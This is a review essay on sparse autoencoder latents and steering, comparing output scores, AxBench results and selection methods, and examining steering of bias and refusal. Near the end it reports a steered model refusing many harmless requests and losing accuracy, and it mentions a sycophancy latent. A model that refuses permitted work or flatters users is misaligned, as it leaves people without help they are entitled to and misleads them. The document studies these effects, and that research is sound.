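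Arad and colleagues checked this using pointwise mutual information, which is positive if two words occur together more often than by chance and negative if less often. For each latent, they compared its top token with the tokens the model generated. Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1 had negative values on average, as expected if the model was generating the top token itself, because a word rarely appears twice in a row. Latents with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher values, whatever their output score. The check covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but its results agree with the examples.

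A researcher who wants text about contact could therefore choose a latent with a fairly high output score and get text about lenses. Arad and colleagues suggest that hybrids may be less suitable for steering. Also requiring a low input score should help to avoid them, though it would discard some latents that might have worked.

### Effects that the scores don't register

The output score tests one next token, after one prompt, against a list of 20 words. This suits the "hair" latent, which makes the model write "hair". Many of the latents that steered Claude had broader effects. The sycophancy latent, for example, made the model praise a user for inventing an old saying. Such a latent may not make any particular word more likely after "In my experience,", so its output score could be low even though it changes whole answers.

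Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent can make Llama write about the tower, even though its top logit lens tokens have no obvious link to the tower. Because of those tokens, it would probably have low input and output scores. A low output score in a middle layer can therefore mean either that the latent has little effect or that it works through later layers in a way its token list doesn't show.

Lindsey and colleagues traced an indirect effect of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to activate a group that the researchers labelled "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas units therefore affected the answer, although the word "Texas" was not in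 the prompt for them to detect and they did not make the model write it.

Latents can also change which parts of the text the model uses. In an attention layer, each token position has a query and a key, and a position attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent's decoder direction would alter queries and keys in the next layer. They looked for latents whose queries concentrated on a few keys, and latents whose keys drew a lot of attention from several queries. Going by each test's median, removing a latent of the first type changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison latent. For the second type, it was 9 to 37 times as much.

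These ratios may be inflated, because the comparison latents may again have been firing more weakly. Even so, they show that some latents affect attention in ways that a list of favoured tokens would not reveal. The latents' potential influence on attention was greatest in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found low scores for both input and output. Effects on attention may explain some of those low scores, but neither study measured both the scores and the influence on attention for the same latents.

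Other effects appear only later in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, units for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line, well before the model wrote the word. Lindsey and colleagues activated units for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They tried a similar intervention at different positions in one poem, and it worked only at the line break. Measuring the next token after "In my experience," would be a poor way to find units like these.

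A latent may also have different effects in different contexts. The sum 4 + 5 on its own activated units that made Claude 3.5 Haiku more likely to write "9". In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the same units also contributed to the multiplication, and the model correctly wrote "27". Testing a latent on a single neutral prompt would capture at most its default effect.

The output score also leaves out suppression, because it uses only the tokens that a latent favours most. Lindsey and colleagues often found late units that fired just before a particular word but made the model less likely to write it. They suspect that these units regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure. One such unit fired where "Austin" was likely to come next and directly lowered that token's logit. A researcher who saw only the activating text would probably conclude that the unit promotes "Austin", but the logit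 lens would show "Austin" near the bottom of the unit's token ranking.

### Describing latents by their effects

The idea of an output-side latent came from work on automatic labelling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) defined an "output feature" as one that causes a property of the output that people can easily explain in words. One example is a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those places have nothing simple in common. Describing the latent's effect is much easier than explaining it by its activating text, which would require a labeller to work out how the model predicts that reputation is about to come up.

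They tested explanations of this kind by giving a second language model some text and asking how probable the explanation $z$ seemed. The intervention score is the average gain from using text written with the latent amplified:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If steered text typically makes the explanation 20 times as probable, the score is about 3. Any latent becomes easy to explain if researchers amplify it until the model writes only one word, so Paulo and colleagues compared latents at a fixed strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the steered and ordinary predictions. Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, this test doesn't require the latent to promote tokens on a logit lens list, so in principle it can detect broader effects.

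Latents from the trained autoencoder scored higher than latents from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than explanations assigned at random. Paulo and colleagues then compared each latent's intervention score with how well an explanation based on activating text identified the tokens where the latent fires. The correlation was slightly negative, so latents that were hard to explain by their inputs were, if anything, a little easier to explain by their effects. An early layer might give a different result, because this one comes from a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model, where Arad and colleagues' survey suggests there are many output-side latents.

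Labelling latents by the text that activates them is still the standard approach, but the labels can be wrong. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that explanations from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, failed 38% of the time. They list misidentified output-side latents as one of four causes.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of writing descriptions of latents. The usual method gives a language model the texts that most activate a latent. A second method gives the model the tokens at the top and bottom of the latent's logit lens list, which takes one matrix multiplication. A third amplifies the latent on 32 random passages and gives the language model the tokens whose logits change most on average.

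They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group activated the latent more on average. For the output test, they generated one set of texts while amplifying the latent and one set for each of two random latents. A judge model then picked the set that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions of residual stream latents that passed, averaged over layers.

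| Basis of the description | Gemma 2 2B, input test | Gemma 2 2B, output test | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit lens | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Measured logit changes | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All three, in one combined prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| All three descriptions, joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

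In Gemma, descriptions based on activating text were better at predicting what activates a latent, and those based on the logit lens or measured logit changes were better at predicting what it does. In Llama's residual stream, the logit lens did about 8 points worse than activating text on the output test, and measured logit changes did no better than activating text. These figures come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and they contradict their claim that the Gemma pattern held for all the models and types of unit they tested. The logit lens's poor result is to be expected given Liu and Deng's finding that it gives few coherent tokens in Llama's early layers.

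Activating text also did much better than guessing on the output test in both models, so what a latent detects is often a useful but incomplete clue to what it does. Combining the two kinds of evidence can help. For example, one latent fires on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. Neither fact is enough to describe it, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

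Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both descriptions of 100 Gemma latents, half of them from the residual stream, to see how often the two sides agree. The descriptions were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the logit lens description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. But the researchers used only descriptions that had passed both tests, which favours latents whose two sides are related. Complete mismatches are probably more common among latents in general.

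In latents that had seemed dead, they also found a link between what activates a latent and which tokens it promotes. For each one, they constructed as many as 1,600 prompts, either from its favoured and suppressed tokens or from descriptions based on those tokens. In Gemma's residual stream, 62% of these latents activated on at least one of their prompts. Counting latents from other parts of the model too, most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token. The test is easy to pass with so many attempts per latent, but the result suggests that a latent's decoder direction often contains information about what activates it, as expected in a model that uses the same matrix for reading and writing tokens.

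## Does choosing latents by their effect on the output make steering work better?

Choosing latents by their effect on the output seems to improve steering in some of Google's Gemma models, but by less than the published figures suggest. Most of the evidence comes from the AxBench benchmark, where latents at first did badly. Several groups have since reported much higher scores for latents chosen more carefully, but most also changed something else, such as the judge, the labels or the set of concepts included in the average. On AxBench, writing an instruction in the prompt still works better than steering with latents.

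### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with latents to ten other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the concepts, they took the automatically generated labels of 500 latents per layer from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

For each concept, they drew ten instructions of the kind people give to chatbots and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how closely it related to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). They used five of the instructions to find the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. The score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its three ratings:

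$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives a score of 0.

Two answers from a later study by Jørgensen and Hansen show how this works. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with a latent for alcohol turned up answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. This answer scored 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

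The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detecting the concept and steering. Difference in means is the simple kind of steering vector that Templeton and colleagues compared with latents. The trained methods and difference in means used up to 144 example texts per concept, half of them about the concept.

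| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

An average of 0.191 means that at least 81% of the answers got a zero on one or more criteria, by the same arithmetic as for Louapre's Eiffel Tower scores. In the smaller model, latents scored 0.177 and 0.151, and prompting scored about 0.7.

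The design puts latents at a disadvantage. The other methods used the label itself or examples written to fit it, so they at least targeted the concept that the judge scored. A latent with a wrong label scores badly even if it steers perfectly towards the concept it actually represents. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result, because the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

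They tried to fix this by picking, for each concept, the latent whose activation best separated the example texts with the concept from those without it. Averaged over the four layers, the chance that the latent's activation was higher on a text with the concept than on one without it rose from about 70% to 92%. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So finding a latent that detects the concept was not enough to improve steering, which is what we would expect if many latents are mainly on the input side.

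### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues argue that latents did badly on AxBench partly because nobody had checked whether they could affect the output. They propose discarding latents with low output scores. A latent scores low if the tokens it most promotes remain unlikely even when it is strongly amplified.

They first tested this filter with their own measure of success. They steered with each latent after 50 short openings, such as "She saw a", and counted how many of the latent's 20 favoured tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random did not significantly change the average. The filter also helped within the later layers alone, so its benefit does not come only from selecting latents in later layers.

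This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A latent that makes "hair" likely after one opening will probably also do so after others. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge looks for the concept described in the label. Arad and colleagues got the following AxBench scores with Gemma 2 9B.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
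|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The scores of 0.546 and 0.470 are about three times those Wu and colleagues reported for latents. But even before filtering, Arad and colleagues' scores were 1.5 times as high as Wu and colleagues' at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31, which must be due to other differences between the two studies. Filtering then raised the scores by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

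There were several such differences. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions, matched to the type of concept (maths problems for a mathematical concept, for instance). They also calculated the score in a different order, averaging each rating over the five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both answers score 0 under the original rule, so their average is 0. But the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it hides failures on individual ratings, which the harmonic mean is meant to penalise.

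These differences affect the filtered and unfiltered runs alike, so we can still compare the two. But Arad and colleagues copied the scores for prompting, LoRA and the other methods from the original paper, so the differences make comparisons with those methods less reliable.

### The concepts that the filter drops

Each AxBench concept comes with one latent. If the filter removes that latent, no other latent replaces it, and the concept is left out of the average. The average can therefore rise without any latent steering better. For example, if five latents score 0.5 and five score 0.1, the average is 0.3, and removing the weaker five raises it to 0.5.

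The other methods did not benefit from this filter, since their scores cover all 500 concepts at each layer. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained after filtering. In their survey of random latents from every layer, a minimum output score of 0.01 removed about 60%, so a minimum of 0.1 may well have removed most of the concepts. The remaining concepts may also be easier to steer towards with any method. A latent with a high output score tends to promote a particular word, and it is easier to make a model mention hair than to make it write about an abstract idea.

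*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. The paper kept only the AxBench concepts on which every method met a minimum standard of quality. When it raised the standard, one method's improvement over the unsteered model rose from 96% to 119%, and another's from 128% to 138%, but only because the stricter standard removed concepts that they handled poorly.

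At layer 20, the filtered latents scored 0.546, which is 87% of ReFT-r1's score, 70% of LoReFT's and 51% of prompting's. Arad and colleagues also report that these latents reach 90.7% of "the best method's performance", but that figure compares them with LoRA, which scored 0.602 and was not the best method at that layer. At layer 31, the filtered latents scored higher than ReFT-r1 but less than half as high as prompting.

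The filter can still help a researcher who has several candidate latents for a concept, or who can choose among concepts, by identifying latents that are likely to steer poorly. But the AxBench scores don't show what happens when someone needs a particular concept and its latent doesn't pass the filter.

### A second test of the filter

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) retested the output-score filter and found no benefit. The test used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and followed the original AxBench procedure, including its judge and its way of choosing steering strengths. Unfiltered latents scored 0.140 on average.

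They compared the output-score filter with their own filter on the same set of answers, keeping the same share of concepts with each. Their filter relies on an AI agent that describes what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, then tests and revises both descriptions. A language model uses the results to judge whether the latent is likely to steer well. Averaged over different shares of concepts kept, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

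Liu and colleagues suggest that, in the smaller model, latents with high output scores were less likely to leave the text fluent and relevant to the instruction. Scores fell once the steering strength went above 2, and from 3 upwards the answers were mostly repeated tokens. The output score uses a strength of 10, so it may favour latents that can force out a word only by wrecking the rest of the sentence. (The two studies define strength in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.)

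Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't refute the earlier one. The studies differ in model size, judge, instructions and the rule for choosing strengths, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the 9B model. But the result does mean that researchers can't assume the filter will work in a new setting. Liu and colleagues' own filter isn't an easy replacement, because the agent used about 758,000 tokens per latent, while an output score takes only seconds to compute. Even with a 23% improvement, the average is only about 0.17, compared with 0.73 for prompting at that layer in the original AxBench results.

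### Choosing latents with gradients

The output score measures a latent's effect after one neutral prompt. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a method called GradSAE to identify which latents matter for a particular answer. GradSAE is essentially attribution, averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

They tested it on questions about short passages of text that Gemma 2 9B could answer correctly. They removed the latents with the highest GradSAE scores at layer 9 and checked how many answers were still exactly right. For comparison, they removed the same number of latents, chosen by highest average activation.

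| Latents removed | Still correct when chosen by activation | Still correct when chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the latents with the smallest positive scores left at least 98% of the answers correct. The gradient is therefore much better than activation at finding latents that an answer depends on.

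Steering was far less successful. Shu and colleagues took two questions about the same passage and replaced the most important latents for one with the most important latents for the other. If those latents were enough to determine the answer, the model should have answered the other question. It gave that question's exact answer in at most 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% for latents chosen by activation. The test was hard because the prompt still contained the original question, but it shows that latents can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it.

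Guo and colleagues also found that gradients predict the effects of steering better than correlations do. For the latents whose activation had the strongest statistical link with the model's answer, they compared the size of that link with the effect of steering. The link overstated the effect by a median factor of about 130 to 400, and for 21 to 50% of the latents, depending on the model, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. Choosing latents this way would therefore often push the model away from the intended answer, while attribution estimated the effect well.

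Gradients have two drawbacks as a guide to steering. They describe the effect of a small change, whereas steering usually makes a large one. Also, multiplying the gradient by the latent's activation gives zero for any latent that is off. Most steering turns on a latent in text that would not activate it, so attribution on that text can't rank the candidates. Shu and colleagues avoided this problem by finding their latents on a different prompt, where those latents were already active.

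### Measuring changes in confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence. They amplify a latent after a neutral prompt and look only at the probability of the most likely next token, whichever token that is. The change is

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{ordinary}} - \log p_{\text{amplified}}$$

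where each $p$ is the probability of the top token in that run. If amplifying the latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about −1.4. If it lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, $\Delta C$ is about 1.4. Wang and colleagues consider latents with large changes in either direction.

Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on the logit lens, so it could pick up a latent like the one for "primary", which made the model write "school". It could also pick up latents that break the model, since making the model very unsure what to write next counts as a large effect. Testing the chosen latents on AxBench is a way to filter those out.

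The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on the residual streams of three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They tested 100 latents from each. The table shows the average steering scores.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

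Wang and colleagues report that their method beats the output score by 52.52% on average. The gains calculated from the scores in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. They may have averaged the percentage gains of individual autoencoders, which would give a lot of weight to those that started with very low scores.

Even the smaller gains are probably overestimates. For each autoencoder, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of latents, some containing only one to five, tested the sets on steering and kept the best one. Choosing a set by its steering score and then reporting that score inflates the result. Suppose each latent has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. A latent picked at random scores 0.2 on average, but testing two random latents and keeping the better one raises the average to 0.36 without any useful criterion for choosing which latents to test. The sets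 chosen by output score were the same size, but Wang and colleagues don't describe testing several of those and keeping the best.

Selecting latents by output score raised the average by 70 to 80% in all three models, including Gemma 2 2B, where Liu and colleagues found no benefit. The two studies used different autoencoders on different layers of that model and kept different numbers of latents, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

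### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Wang and colleagues also asked whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They counted a latent as interpretable if a language model could use its description to predict which passages would activate it. Across the 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 latents active per token.

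According to the paper's abstract, this correlation vanishes among the latents that steer best. However, the analysis behind that claim compared each autoencoder's interpretability with its percentage gain from selecting latents. It found a correlation of −0.07, which is not clearly different from zero. This shows that more interpretable autoencoders don't gain proportionally more from selection, but they may still be better for steering afterwards. For example, if selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, both gain 100%, but the first still scores twice as high.

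### Relabelling latents from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen started from the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users ask questions about subjects such as cooking, law or physics and tag them by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post that activate it. If this share was above some threshold, they counted the latent as predicting a tag. They then looked for pairs of latents and tags that matched well, using the score

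$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number where it wrongly predicts it, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is, and with their settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts.

Suppose a latent finds 500 of 1,000 posts tagged "baseball" and also fires on 50 posts without the tag. Its ordinary F1 score, which uses a weight of 1, is 0.65, but a weight of 10 lowers the score to 0.50. The score favours latents that fire on much of a post about the topic and hardly ever elsewhere.

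Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs from each forum. They then clamped these latents in Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, and scored the answers as in AxBench. On several forums, the latents did about as well as LoRA had in the AxBench paper. A set of 100 random latents with their usual Neuronpedia labels scored much lower, about as low as Wu and colleagues had found.

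LoRA's score comes from the original 500 concepts, while the latents' score comes only from the topics that matched them best, so the two aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new topics, and it still beat the latents. Prompting also scored higher than it had on the Neuronpedia labels, so the new topics were easier for both methods. But easier topics don't explain all of the latents' improvement. When the judge rated only how well an answer included the concept, the latents did nearly as well as prompting, whereas latents with Neuronpedia labels had been far behind.

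The AI judge may have underrated the latents. When the model was steered with a latent for ornithology, it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this answer 0 for including the concept. It also gave 0 to an answer about a horse when the model was steered with a latent for cavalry. Danish students in a small trial tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the judge.

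Jørgensen and Hansen's results were only slightly worse when they left out the output score. This is weak evidence against the filter, because their minimum score of 0.001 was lenient and they also chose the latents for matching a topic well. They could not get good steering from Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope autoencoders, so their approach may depend on something particular to Gemma or its autoencoders.

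### Poor labels or poor selection?

Labels were probably part of the problem. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which they had reliable descriptions of both the activating text and the effect on the output. For 71% of them, the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of these differences made sense. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". But for 7% of the latents, there was no clear connection. One fires on "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst" and "enquiry". If AxBench tested whether this latent could produce text about progress, it would probably fail even if it had its usual effect.

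But better labels can't be the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues used example texts to find latents that really detected each concept, steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested the latents from their pipeline with the old Neuronpedia labels. These latents steered better than random ones, even when the pipeline ignored the output score. The labels came from the same source in both groups, so the choice of latents must have made a difference. (The chosen latents may still have had more accurate labels than most, because a latent that fires cleanly on one topic is easier to label.)

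Both groups chose latents by what the latents detect, but only one got better steering. This is probably because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 concepts, however obscure, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched across all the latents and forum tags and kept only the best matches. A latent that fires on most of a post about baseball probably represents the topic as a whole, whereas the best latent for an obscure label may just detect a particular word.

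So a large part of the improvement since AxBench probably comes from dropping concepts that have no good latent. Dropping them is useful for showing that some latents can control a model's output, but less useful for someone who needs a particular concept. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts in advance, let each method search all the latents for the best one, and average over every concept, including the failures. Giving better labels to randomly chosen latents would also show how much the labels matter on their own.

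### Latents compared with difference vectors

Even if careful selection helps, difference vectors may steer just as well without an autoencoder. On AxBench, they beat unfiltered latents at all four layers, though only narrowly at layer 31 of the 9B model. They need example texts for each concept, but these are easy to generate. Arad and colleagues' filtered latents scored higher than difference vectors at both layers tested, but that comparison used a different judge and fewer concepts.

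*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single latents with difference vectors on tasks where a program can check the result, which avoids relying on an unreliable judge. Xie ran Gemma 2 9B on prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in JSON (a standard data format). The candidate latents were among the most active at the end of the prompt only when the instruction was present. Because Xie chose latents by their activation, the study doesn't test whether choosing them by their effect on the output would help.

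For JSON, steering with the difference vector made the model produce the right format 97.6% of the time without any instruction. Steering with the three candidate latents individually worked 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, although Neuronpedia linked all three to JSON. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked 67.1% of the time. The candidates looked equally relevant from their labels, so only testing their effects could have distinguished them.

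The results were different for writing in lowercase. The difference vector succeeded 95.6% of the time and two latents 92.2% and 91.1%, compared with 80.0% for a direct instruction. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 90 answers, which would make the gap between the difference vector and the better latent only three answers. Neither latent's label had any obvious connection with lowercase, so someone searching by label would have missed both.

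Xie also reports that latents worked better than difference vectors for making the model reason step by step on school-level maths problems. A constant push made the model repeat words, so Xie started with a very strong push and reduced it almost to nothing within about nine tokens. The effect was similar to adding a guiding word to the prompt. This suggests that the latent mainly had to get the model to start reasoning, and the model could then continue by itself.

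Two newer papers show more clearly what the latents themselves contribute, although neither uses autoencoders trained on the residual stream. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trained an autoencoder on a collection of steering vectors and filtered the directions it found. The filtered directions did better than difference vectors. Some randomly chosen steering vectors passed the same filter in seven settings, and in five of those they also did better than difference vectors, so part of the gain came from the filter. The autoencoder still helped, since its directions beat the random vectors in six of the seven settings, and 36 of its directions passed the filter compared with 13 random vectors.

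*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used gradients to adjust latents for attention queries until the model wrote in a chosen style. For text meant to show understanding of a subject, the method scored 0.950 on the AxBench scale, compared with 0.752 for a difference vector. But optimising an ordinary dense vector scored 0.907, so most of the advantage in that case seems to come from the optimisation rather than the latents.

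## Can latents control broad behaviours, and what else changes when they do?

Making a model write about hair or the Eiffel Tower is a narrow kind of control. Developers care more about dispositions, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, flatters its users or gives malicious advice. Several groups have shifted such dispositions by steering with a single latent, sometimes by a large amount. Steering with some latents left the model's general ability almost untouched, while steering with others destroyed much of its knowledge and arithmetic.

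It is also harder to attribute a change in disposition to a particular latent than to attribute a new topic to one. A random latent would hardly ever make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. But strong steering in any direction might make a model more biased, less malicious or quicker to change its mind, because it disrupts the model. To rule this out, researchers need to steer with random latents at the same strength and show that these have less effect, which only some of them did.

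### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate experiments with measurements on 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder. Most of these latents concern social bias or politics, including age stereotypes, gender roles, left-wing politics and opposition to abortion, but a few concern other topics, such as Asian food (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*).

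The researchers steered with each latent at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the model's knowledge with MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). For all 29 latents, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. They therefore looked for changes in bias between −5 and 5, using multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and BBQ, a benchmark that measures how far a model relies on stereotypes about age, gender, disability and six other categories.

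Many effects matched the latents' labels. Raising the anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising the left-wing latent lowered it by 47% (both apparently in percentage points). Setting a latent for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced the score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ.

Other effects would have been hard to guess from the activating text. A latent labelled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent that fires on text about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

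An example in the appendix suggests how steering towards awareness of bias could increase measured bias. The model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it gave several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it did not complete the sentence and wrote about women in elementary teaching instead. The latent seems to make the model write about gender and jobs, which a benchmark can easily count as stereotyping.

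Some of the unexpected effects may come from the model's associations rather than from a badly chosen latent. Durmus and colleagues also gave the model written instructions to hold certain views on abortion. The share of anti-immigration answers then ranged from 16% to 51%, although the instructions did not mention immigration. If the model has learned that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, even a perfect latent for opposing abortion would affect its answers on immigration. It is less clear that this could explain the link between gender and age.

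The researchers compared the 29 latents with each other, not with random ones. This comparison is still somewhat useful, because the small effect of the immigrant jobs latent shows that not every push changes the answers on immigration. But they had picked nearly all the latents for their relevance to bias or politics, so we don't know how much an unrelated latent would change the age bias score. They also drew only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy, and singled out the most promising latents after seeing the results.

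### Strengthening refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on layer 6 and recorded which latents were active while the model refused one dangerous request. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped candidate latents to 12, left the error term in place, and measured refusals on 250 other prompts. One latent raised refusals most consistently, and they tested it further with clamp values of 10 and 12.

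The table compares it with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, many of them deceptive. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. All figures are percentages.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
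| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At 12, the model's refusal rate rose by 38 percentage points on harmful requests and by 62 points on harmless ones. The latent mostly made the model more likely to refuse any request, rather than better at recognising harmful ones. It also reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 56% to 33%. The system prompt reduced that rate to 29% with almost no loss of accuracy.

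Accuracy fell because the model got more answers wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers. On MMLU, the model also developed a strong preference for option C. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so at 12 the model kept only about a quarter of its lead over guessing. A similar preference for one option could also distort multiple-choice tests of political views or bias, which is another reason to include random latents.

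O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the damage was specific to refusal by amplifying a latent that makes the model discuss Western philosophy. Accuracy sometimes fell even further, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the harm to the model's abilities doesn't seem to come from improving safety. But they had chosen the philosophy latent for its clear effect on the text, so this comparison can't show what a random latent would do at the same strength. Their search does provide a partial control for the effect on refusals, since several other latents did not increase refusals when clamped to 12.

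Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a latent from its own autoencoder produced a similar trade-off. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares an automatic latent-steering tool with prompting on a range of behaviours, also found that steering tended to make the text less coherent.

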